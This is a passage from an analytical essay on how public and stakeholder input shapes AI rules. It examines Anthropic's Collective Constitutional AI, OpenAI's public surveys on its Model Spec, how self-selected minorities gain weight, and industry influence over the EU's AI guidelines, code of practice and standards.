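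OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour such as sycophancy even when A/B tests look good, and that it will give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also plans to let interested users try some models early and comment on them. That should produce more detailed criticism than thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, although people who volunteer for early access are likely to be keener on the product than most users.

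### Which judgments to ask a crowd for

The evidence supports using crowds for some tasks much more than for others.

| Task | Nearest comparison with experts | Reasonable use of a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Listing possible harms | Auditors named about half the groups that researchers expected (Jackson and colleagues) | Add coverage by keeping every distinct concern, including those only one person raises |
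| Finding bad outputs | Online participants' flags held up as often as specialists' (IMDA) | Search widely, with trained people checking the reports |
| Rating how severe a harm is | Auditors' ratings rose only slightly with researchers' scores (Jackson and colleagues) | Rough ranking, after testing whether wording changes the answers |
| Checking news stories | Small balanced groups agreed with fact-checkers about as well as fact-checkers agreed with each other (Allen and colleagues) | First check on claims that need no specialist knowledge |
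| Settling moral dilemmas | None, because nobody has an agreed set of right answers | Learn what people would object to |
| Judging effects that build up over time | Users liked an update that some testers doubted (OpenAI) | Report problems, with approval ratings given little weight |

Crowds do best when one correct report is enough and somebody can verify it. A vocal minority then does little damage to accuracy, though it can waste the checkers' time and draw attention away from faults that other people would have reported. The danger is greater when the organiser averages ratings or counts votes, because a shared bias or an overactive group then changes the result.

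IMDA found human testing and annotation so demanding that it is looking for ways to automate them. It also plans to turn the participants' examples into standard tests that developers can run on new models. Those tests could easily check for the stereotypes that participants found in 2024, but someone who knows the culture would still have to identify new ones.

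## What AI companies did with public input

A company still has to decide what to do with the public's answers, even if the public judges well. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published enough detail for outsiders to follow public input from the first question to the finished rule. At both companies, a few employees made most of the decisions along the way.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a sample of Americans to help write the rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write that they believe the result was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

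A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its tools did not track. Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, the researchers made everyone vote on 30 statements before writing one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 survived moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes each, so a typical person voted on roughly one in seven of the surviving statements. (The published average of 34 appears to be the number of votes divided by the number of statements, not by the number of people.)

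A vocal minority would have struggled to take over this process, because only invited people could take part and all of them had to vote. Writing statements was optional, so a few keen participants may have written many of them, but a statement reached the constitution only if other participants supported it.

Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which is high only when both groups tend to agree, and turned the top ones into 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists them alongside the 58 principles the company had written itself.

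Roughly half of the concepts in the public's list and Anthropic's overlap. The public's list puts more emphasis on objectivity and clear answers, and it tends to encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's tends to discourage bad behaviour. It also covers accessibility for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's does not. Anthropic's list has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries. The public's list has no equivalent; the Americans who answered the survey had little reason to think about users in those countries. It also has no equivalent of Anthropic's three principles against appearing to give medical, legal or financial advice.

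Some of the public's principles are too vague to guide a model. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and another is to choose the response that is "most acceptable". Others conflict, such as one favoring responses that are as law-abiding as possible and one favoring responses "without filter". The researchers left the model to settle such conflicts and say that the trade-offs need much more human input.

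Huang and colleagues also found little polarisation in the votes, and suggest that public participation could help overcome partisan divides. But people easily agree on statements this general. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be respectful, but the researchers acknowledge that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The researchers were open about how many judgment calls they made, and they released their data so that others could try different ones.

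| Choice | What the researchers did | How it could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it | Excludes people whom AI may affect without their knowing much about it |
| Seed statements | Wrote 21 examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution | Shows early participants what a rule is supposed to look like |
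| Moderation | Removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand | Lets staff decide what counts as irrelevant |
| Cut-off | Kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution | Excludes ideas that a longer list would have included |
| Merging | Had three people combine similar statements | Makes an idea count once, however many people proposed it |
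| Rewording | Turned each statement into an instruction beginning "Choose the response that" | Can change a statement's meaning |

The researchers screened participants because pilots without screening had produced poor data. They assumed the screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But if even half of the other 42% failed the screening questions, the sample would represent only the better-informed four-fifths of the country.

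Moderators removed the proposal that "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. That was reasonable in 2023. Since then, companies have released models that can act outside a conversation, and many people would want a say in whether such a model should ever report its user to the police.

Rewording could weaken a rule. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which the moderators expanded into a statement that the AI should never sexually harass users. Under the corresponding principle in the final list, the model should choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This replaced the ban the participant had asked for with a comparison between two responses, both of which might be unacceptable.

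The cut-off probably mattered most. It was a score of 0.723, which a statement would reach if about 85% of each opinion group agreed with it. Two of the researchers' own seed statements took a side on contested questions. One said the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and the other said it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. Neither is among the 75 principles. A high threshold stops one group from imposing its rules on the other, but it also leaves the company or the model to answer the hardest questions.

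### How the two models compared

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. Everything else was the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds, so any difference in behaviour should come from the constitutions.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested for this with questions that leave out the information needed to answer them. A question might describe an old man and a young man trying to use an app, then ask which of them is bad with technology. A model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. The publicly guided model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, which included age, religion and race, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. On six of the nine, it also showed less bias than Claude Instant 1.2, a model Anthropic was selling at the time.

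The two models were nearly equal on most other tests. The last two rows of the table are Elo scores, a type of rating borrowed from chess. The researchers calculated them from 500 comparisons between each pair of models, with Claude Instant 1.2 set at zero.

| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
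| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness or "harmfulness" (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The last row is hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues label it "harmfulness" in their results table, which would make a lower score better. In their text, they call the same scores "harmlessness", which would make a lower score worse, and then conclude that people found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more "helpful". They probably mean harmlessness, because they use that word wherever they describe the test. If so, raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution on safety. The gap was small and only just statistically significant. A model with a 22-point lead would win about 53% of direct comparisons.

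Another test compared each model's answers with those of different political groups in American opinion surveys. The publicly guided model's answers matched every group's less closely, by two to three percentage points, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The lower match is consistent with what participants had asked for, which was an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their politics. The same tendency may explain part of the improvement on bias, because declining to guess is the correct answer to a question such as which man is bad with technology.

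After studying both constitutions, two of the researchers also wrote prompts designed to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the publicly guided model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The explanation was probably an improvement on the refusal, but because the prompts were designed to bring out differences, the examples do not show how often ordinary users would notice one.

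The experiment shows that changing the constitution changed the model, but not that the change had to come from the public. The bias scores might have fallen just as far if an Anthropic employee had added a sentence about disability and several about impartiality. A third model, trained on principles from an independent panel of specialists, would have helped to separate the effect of who wrote the rules from the effect of what they wrote.

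### OpenAI's grant programme

OpenAI began by funding outside teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2023 it received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and gave ten teams $100,000 each. OpenAI published the results in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

Many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. OpenAI concluded that a good process should capture deeper values that change slowly, and be sensitive enough or run often enough to detect changes in views. A single survey cannot show whether the views it records are lasting values.

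Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to approve of how models behaved. A company that surveys people online may therefore overestimate public approval of its models. It was difficult to reach people offline and to include all participants equally. For example, a team in the Philippines found that speech-recognition software was poor at transcribing participants who spoke Tagalog or other local languages.

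One team found a small group in every session who felt strongly that an AI assistant should never refuse certain questions. Because the group was small, majority votes produced results that its members strongly opposed. Unlike a vocal minority, the group had no outsized influence. The team showed that a process could still produce widely acceptable rules. Each guideline that its American participants produced, including one on vaccine information, had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents.

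### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

After the grants, OpenAI set up a team to bring public input into its own models. By February 2025, it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said early results had led to some changes in the Model Spec. In August 2025, it published a fuller study with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

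Participants judged responses to invented requests without reading the Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 requests for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each request, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking and rated a list of criteria for a good answer. Three responses represented different opinions about how to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had another model use the Spec to rank the same four responses. Its rankings matched participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

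Four responses make six pairs, so if OpenAI's 80% figure is a share of pairs, a participant and the ranker typically disagreed about just over one pair per request, and random guessing would have scored 50%. More importantly, OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already learned from data on human preferences before it read the Spec, so part of the agreement may come from that earlier training. Running the ranker again without the Spec, or with a quite different one, would show how much.

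OpenAI then used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes:

- In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants.
- In the human-led method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. A model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it.

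The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as how important participants would consider indirect signs that a user was suicidal. But one person cannot read a million participants' explanations, so OpenAI expects the human-led method to work less well as the surveys grow. If OpenAI relies more on automation, it will increasingly use a model to interpret what the public meant.

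### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI staff weighed each proposal against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants could not have seen. The company was more open to proposals that clarified an existing principle than to those that changed one. It was also less willing to change the rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which users cannot override. The public therefore had the most influence over rules that individual users could often change for themselves.

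OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, describes one adopted change and two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever its topic, including content about a particular politician or party | Adopted | It clarified a rule that already allowed general persuasive content |
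| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused | It could make political targeting of individuals possible on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It fitted what OpenAI already intended, but needed more research and safeguards |

OpenAI adopted a clarification of its own rule, postponed something it already wanted to do, and refused the one proposal that went against its policy. The public did not move the company to a new position in any of these cases, though other changes it adopted may have gone further.

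The refusal was sensible in itself, because someone who compares four versions of a campaign letter cannot see what would happen if a political party sent ten million letters, each written for its recipient. But a company can give this kind of reason for refusing almost anything, and nobody outside the company had the power to test OpenAI's reason.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The survey deserves little credit for this, since OpenAI had intended to allow it anyway. OpenAI also gives this case as an example of the study's limits, because participants ranked responses without having to consider children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

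OpenAI lists several other limits. The sample was small, and staff chose the requests that participants saw. Any ranker has to interpret the Spec, which leaves a lot open. People find automated steps hard to follow, so a process with so many of them may not seem legitimate. Some disagreements between participants reflect cultural divides, and no single default can satisfy every side. The baseline responses came from an older approach to safety. OpenAI also never showed participants the final proposals, so it does not know whether participants would have recognised the proposals as their own.

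### Problems found, values and acceptance

Public input exposed some weaknesses in both companies' rules. Anthropic's list had no principle on accessibility, and OpenAI's rule on political content was ambiguous. Neither company compared its results with those of an independent expert panel, so it is unclear whether the public was the best source for these corrections. A disability organisation would probably have spotted the gap in Anthropic's list quickly.

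The evidence that the resulting rules match people's considered values is weaker. Neither company had participants discuss the questions with one another or hear from specialists. Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation would have produced a more reflective result, and that participants should have seen examples of how a model behaves under different principles. OpenAI did show examples, but its participants never had to weigh one principle against another. Opinions changed quickly in the grant programme, so some of the rankings might have been different a week later.

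Neither company reported whether participants, or anyone else, thought the process was fair. A team in the grant programme had found that people considered an AI-assisted process trustworthy and legitimate when it also included steps without AI, such as a final vote. OpenAI held no such vote in its own study. It could have done so fairly easily, because 685 of the original participants returned for a later study, in which they ranked new responses instead.

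### What the companies have done since

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that OpenAI's participants had rated and written. The cleaned dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. It comes in a full version that keeps conflicting criteria and a core version that keeps up to four compatible ones per request.

The core version loses some of the disagreement found in the full version. On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants in the full version on average favoured presenting both sides, but a criterion that the model should take a clear, one-sided position also received a positive average rating. The core version asks only for the pros and cons. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core criteria often reflect the dominant views among participants.

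The full version has the opposite weakness, because one enthusiast can count as much as 16 people with moderate views. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10, but when a participant wrote a new criterion, nobody else saw or rated it. To score a model's response, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average therefore contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points, as many as a criterion that one person writes and rates 10.

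The scores partly reflect what people want. In a follow-up study with 982 people, 297 of them new, participants preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI offers the scores as a way to diagnose differences between models and people, not as a target for training, and warns that a higher score is "not always better".

A small amount of public input has gone into the rules for models that people use. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 version of the Spec included several improvements from the survey, in the sections on safety limits and truthfulness. The notes on the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates do not mention the survey or any successor to it. In March 2026, OpenAI listed public feedback as one of four regular sources of changes, along with problems found internally, new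 policies and new products. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

Anthropic also made limited use of its experiment. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported that it had added one principle from the public's list, on respect for disability rights. Outside experts advised on its January 2026 constitution, which is no longer a list of principles. In the company's large survey of Americans, 47% chose making AI companies legally liable for harm as one of the best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Anthropic relates the results to its government policy proposals, such as mandatory safety testing, and does not mention Claude's constitution.

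OpenAI also rewrote the Spec in October 2026, reorganising it around five values, including honesty and human agency, and removing most of the detailed guidance on style. Its summary of the changes, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, does not mention public input. The 2025 clarifications may have survived, but survey participants can't tell from the summary. A public log linking each rule to the input behind it would let them check.

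## How small groups gain weight in open calls and stakeholder bodies

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the participants in their main experiments, but governments more often issue an open call for comments. A small group can supply half the comments to an open call without breaking any rule, because its members are more likely to respond.

### Self-selection

Suppose a group makes up a share m of the population. Its members respond at a rate r, and everyone else responds at a rate s. The group's share of all responses is then

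mr / (mr + (1 − m)s).

In a city of a million adults, a group that makes up 2% of the population has 20,000 members. If 5% of them respond, they send 1,000 comments. If 0.1% of the other 980,000 adults respond, they send 980. The group is 2% of the population but supplies just over half of the comments, which gives it a weight ratio of about 25.

The result depends on how r compares with s, and not on how high either of them is.

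| How likely members are to respond, compared with others | Share of responses from a 2% group | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2% | 1 |
| 5 times as likely | 9% | 4.6 |
| 10 times | 17% | 8.5 |
| 50 times | 51% | 25 |
| 200 times | 80% | 40 |

A bigger response is therefore not necessarily more representative. If the city advertises more and both response rates double, it receives 3,960 comments and the group still sends half of them. If the advertising reaches only people outside the group and raises their rate to 0.5%, the group's share falls to 17%.

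Response rates are so low that a modest effort can greatly change the result. The American consultation on openly available models drew 326 comments, roughly one for every 800,000 adults. If one association had persuaded another 330 people to write, their comments would have made up half of the total. Aaronson and Moreno observe that the few who respond to such calls tend to be insiders who know how to influence policy. None of the three governments they studied advertised its call widely. In Colombia, 79.5% of respondents listed education, research and innovation among their areas of expertise.

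Self-selection can also distort a result when no organised group exists. A rule might have mild support from 70% of people and strong opposition from 30%. If 3% of the opponents and 0.5% of the supporters write in, 72% of the comments will oppose the rule.

### Why some groups organise

The economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation for such differences in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a proposed rule would cost five AI companies €20 million each and save 50 million people €4 each. The public has €200 million at stake, twice as much as the companies. A detailed submission costs €50,000 in staff time. A company that thinks its submission has a 1% chance of stopping the rule will pay for it, because the expected gain is €200,000. A citizen would gain only €4 even if their submission were certain to save the rule, and would get the €4 anyway if someone else's submission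 saved it.

Large groups also find it harder to act together. Five companies can meet in one room and notice if one isn't contributing, but 50 million people can't. Olson thought that large groups mostly organise when they can compel people to join, as some trade unions have, or can offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as insurance or a professional journal. Members' dues then pay for staff, who can also lobby.

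Olson conceded that the theory fits economic interests better than causes that people join out of conviction. Many people comment on AI policy with no money at stake, and online forms have cut the time it takes to a few minutes. A vocal minority may therefore consist of firms with a lot to lose or of citizens who care intensely. People who would be moderately affected and have other things to do are the most likely to be missing.

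### Heavy users and public meetings

People who respond also differ in how much they write. The web-usability consultant Jakob Nielsen proposed a rule of thumb in 2006 that in most online communities, 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% produce most of the content. The exact split varies. Pew found in 2019 that among American adults on Twitter, the most active 10% wrote 80% of the tweets, which gives them a weight ratio of 8. On average, they each wrote 36 times as many tweets as the other users.

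Repeat comments multiply the effect of self-selection. If each respondent from the city's 2% group sends three comments while everyone else sends one, the group's share of comments rises from 51% to 75%.

Attending a meeting takes more effort than posting online, and the people who do it are also unusual. The political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns, then matched the speakers to voter and property records. Speakers were older than other voters, more often male and much more likely to own their homes. About 63% opposed the housing project under discussion, and about 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, most voters in the same places voted to keep a state law that makes affordable housing easier to build. The comparison is imperfect, because someone can support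 affordable housing in general and still object to a particular project nearby.

When the pandemic moved such meetings online, the same researchers found that speakers were about as unrepresentative as before. Making participation easier does not correct the imbalance if it mainly helps people who already wanted to speak.

### Mistaking volume for prevalence

If most respondents to a draft make the same complaint, it is easy to remember and looks widespread. A summary may accurately report that "most respondents" object, but this may have become "most people" by the time a minister repeats it.

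Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found a similar error in the experiments they reported in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (2007). When participants saw one group member express an opinion three times, they judged it almost as common in the group as when three members each expressed it once.

Politicians seem to make this mistake too. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked American state politicians to estimate opinion in their own districts and compared the answers with survey data. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Broockman and Skovron suggest one possible cause is that conservative citizens contacted politicians' offices more often.

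The mistake is harder to avoid when a campaign is the most visible evidence, as in Britain's consultation on AI and copyright and the protests over GPT-4o.

### Prolific raters and leaderboards

The same arithmetic applies to the raters who help train a model. Suppose five full-time raters judge 2,000 pairs of answers each, while 95 occasional raters judge 50 each. The five make up 5% of the raters but supply 68% of the comparisons. If they like long answers, the reward model will probably learn to score long answers higher.

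Giving each rater equal weight would reduce this effect, but it would not make the raters representative of users. In 2022, OpenAI reported that it had relied on about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the company acknowledged that it was aligning the model with their preferences, not with human values in general.

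Chatbot Arena, the best-known public leaderboard, asks volunteers to compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, then ranks the models by the results. Researchers found in 2025 that a small number of coordinated votes could noticeably change a model's position, even though the site had collected more than a million votes. Models near the top are often so close that a slight shift reorders them. The site's operators have since worked with researchers on defences. A leaderboard can still help separate strong models from weak ones, but a difference of one or two places is poor evidence of what the public prefers.

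### The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI

A multi-stakeholder body has a limited number of seats, so a campaign cannot flood it. Influence depends instead on who gets a seat, who meets the drafters, and whose agreement the organiser needs. Organisers can exclude most of the population before the discussion starts. Rasky (2022), in *Workshopping AI*, examined Canadian workshops on AI and society that the organisers described as inclusive and diverse. They had invited experts, "thought leaders" and "community leaders", but apparently no lay people. (The published documents gave few details of the participants.)

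In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write ethics guidelines. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, half of the members came from industry, with 23 from companies such as Google, Airbus and IBM and three from industry associations. Ten came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four were specialists in ethics.

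Three of the group's members had links to the software company SAP. One was an SAP AI expert, another headed a lobbying organisation that represented SAP, and the third, the group's chairman, sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of the four ethicists. The group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, they proposed prohibiting uses including autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger says that industry members then pressed to remove the term. The final guidelines, published in April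 2019, contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". They describe "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

In slides for the European Parliament a few weeks earlier, Metzinger (2019) had called the guidelines strongly industry-dominated and objected that some situations allow no ethically acceptable trade-off. After publication, in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he described them as a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject. By "ethics washing" he means that companies prolong a debate about ethics to delay or prevent laws. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages the group did not use, shared his disappointment.

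This account comes mainly from members who lost the argument. The head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, whom Pachl named as a leading opponent of the red lines, declined to comment. The Commission had chosen the members after an open call for applications, and the group published draft guidelines for comment. Companies also had a legitimate reason to take part, since they would have to apply the guidelines.

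Academics, as well as industry, got text removed. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as machines that become conscious or escape human control. Two other academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed, so the group cut it to a footnote. Two of the 52 members could do this because the group wanted a text that every member would endorse. In a consensus body, a member's influence depends more on how much the organiser would mind losing them than on how many others agree with them.

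The industry members' success did not last, because elected legislators later revived, in part, three of the four ideas that the expert group had refused to call red lines. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some forms of social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places and requires many systems to disclose that they are AI, although it exempts military uses. The group's ethicists had little direct power over the Commission either. Two of them complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts when it drew up its 2020 plans for AI.

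### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

A member's threat to leave a stakeholder body works only if the other members need that member to stay. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with researchers and civil society. They promised corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on its board, and by 2020 it had over 100 member organisations, many of them non-profits.

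Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said that it had learned from other members but had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership to support one.

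Access Now was only one member, and other civil-society groups stayed. But its complaint shows that the number of seats can be a poor measure of influence. Non-profits could fill half the board and most of the membership list without gaining any power over a company's products, because the companies did not have to adopt the Partnership's recommendations. The companies also did not need Access Now's approval for anything, so its departure did them little harm beyond some bad publicity.

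### The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The companies had much more leverage over the EU's code of practice, because the Commission wanted them to sign it. The code is a voluntary document that explains how a company can comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to deal with "systemic risks", which could affect society as a whole.

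The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI looked very open. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session in September 2024 and then discussed drafts in four working groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. Participants could also comment in writing, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* reports that the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone.

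Companies that provide the models also attended separate workshops with the chairs. In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission said this was because the code was mainly addressed to them, and it promised to share high-level minutes with all participants.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report written with the German campaign group LobbyControl, describes how this worked in practice. Of the nearly 400 organisations permitted to take part, a little over 30, including 15 American companies, seem to have been invited to the provider workshops. The rest submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on one another's, and organisers normally took the ten most popular. During the meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react only with emojis. According to the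 report's sources, they never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops.

Some of these restrictions worsened the obstacles that Olson thought keep large groups from organising. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Several civil-society groups had one or two people to follow the entire process. They had to apply for speaking slots before seeing the document under discussion.

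Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right in terms of numbers, since providers made up only about 8% of the organisations. But a provider that could question the chairs directly for an afternoon probably had more influence than dozens of groups competing for ten questions.

The Commission rejected the criticism. A spokesperson said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels (Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of workshops for providers only. The Commission had earlier given a better defence, that people who will have to carry out a rule know things about it that others do not. That justifies consulting them separately, but not withholding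 the minutes. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the providers were already on their fourth round. One participant said organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and much of its account relies on anonymous insiders. It also raised a concern about the consultants who helped run the process. Wavestone, the French firm that led them, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and its two partners also had ties to large technology companies. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, a task that can affect which arguments the drafters notice. The two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). A professor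 of public management whom the groups consulted said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem.

### What changed between the drafts

The table tracks four changes. It draws on Corporate Europe Observatory; Communia (2025), which defends users' rights in copyright law; and *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields.

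| Subject | Change | Who had asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to stop systems producing copyright-infringing output | Deleted in the second draft | AI companies and some civil-society groups |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Moved in the third draft from risks that companies must assess to an optional list | Google and Microsoft, in identical wording |
| Datasets obtained from others | "Copyright due diligence" became "reasonable efforts" to obtain information in the third draft | AI companies |
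| Copyright duties in general | "Best efforts" became firm commitments in the final version | Closer to what writers' groups wanted |

The second change provoked the most anger. Civil-society groups protested that the third draft had also made protections against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary (CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025)). According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters replied that developers of general-purpose models cannot know every later use of their models, so companies that build products on them should be responsible for fundamental rights. This makes sense for a recruitment tool that another company has designed badly, but less sense if the underlying model treats some dialects as a sign of low intelligence, because every product built on it would then have the same fault. CDT's *Third Draft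 of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the AI Act includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of risk.

The shared wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, but it doesn't prove that their lobbying caused the change. The drafters may have accepted the argument on its merits, and the second draft had already separated mandatory risks from optional ones. But the final code does not restore discrimination to the mandatory list, which names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

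Given the other rows, it is harder to describe the drafting as a contest between industry and the public. Civil society groups disagreed with each other. Communia welcomed the deletion of the output measures because companies would in effect have needed filters that could also block lawful speech, whereas writers wanted stronger protection for their work. Some changes in the final version also went against the companies. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human-rights group WITNESS, which had criticised the third draft, welcomed the final version's stronger transparency requirements.

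Late in the process, the companies' greatest leverage was the threat not to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, reported that a few American companies had private meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. They argue that officials had come to judge the code's success by whether the companies signed, which gave each company a reason to hold out for concessions. Reporters Without Borders walked out but gained no such leverage. Other campaigners stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them.

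Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati think the Commission overestimated the threat. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and the Commission could have given the code general validity without their signatures. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed.

The code's content now has practical consequences because the EU's AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The office gained this power on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The legal analysis *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code and that providers keep considerable discretion over how to comply. A member of the European Parliament complained of possible discrepancies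 between the code and the Act, which led the European Ombudsman to ask the Commission for clarification (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

### Standards committees and the 2026 inquiry

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards in a joint committee. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates the work, and later complained to the Ombudsman.

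The European Commission replied in February 2026 that civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. If that is correct, the complaint about numbers is wrong. But the figure comes from the experts' answers to a questionnaire, and the membership list does not show who employs them. An "independent" might be a consultant who works for technology companies, which is why the complainants wanted consultants to name their clients. If answering was optional, the results may also reflect self-selection.

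The Commission also defended industry's central role, arguing that standards require technical expertise and that companies are their main users. It noted that a small-business association leads the working group on risk management, and that a consumer association has experts in every working group. The EU gives four such organisations about €4.2 million a year in total to help them take part in standard-setting on all subjects. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, reports that five large technology companies spent over €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. The two sums cover different activities but give an idea of the difference in resources.

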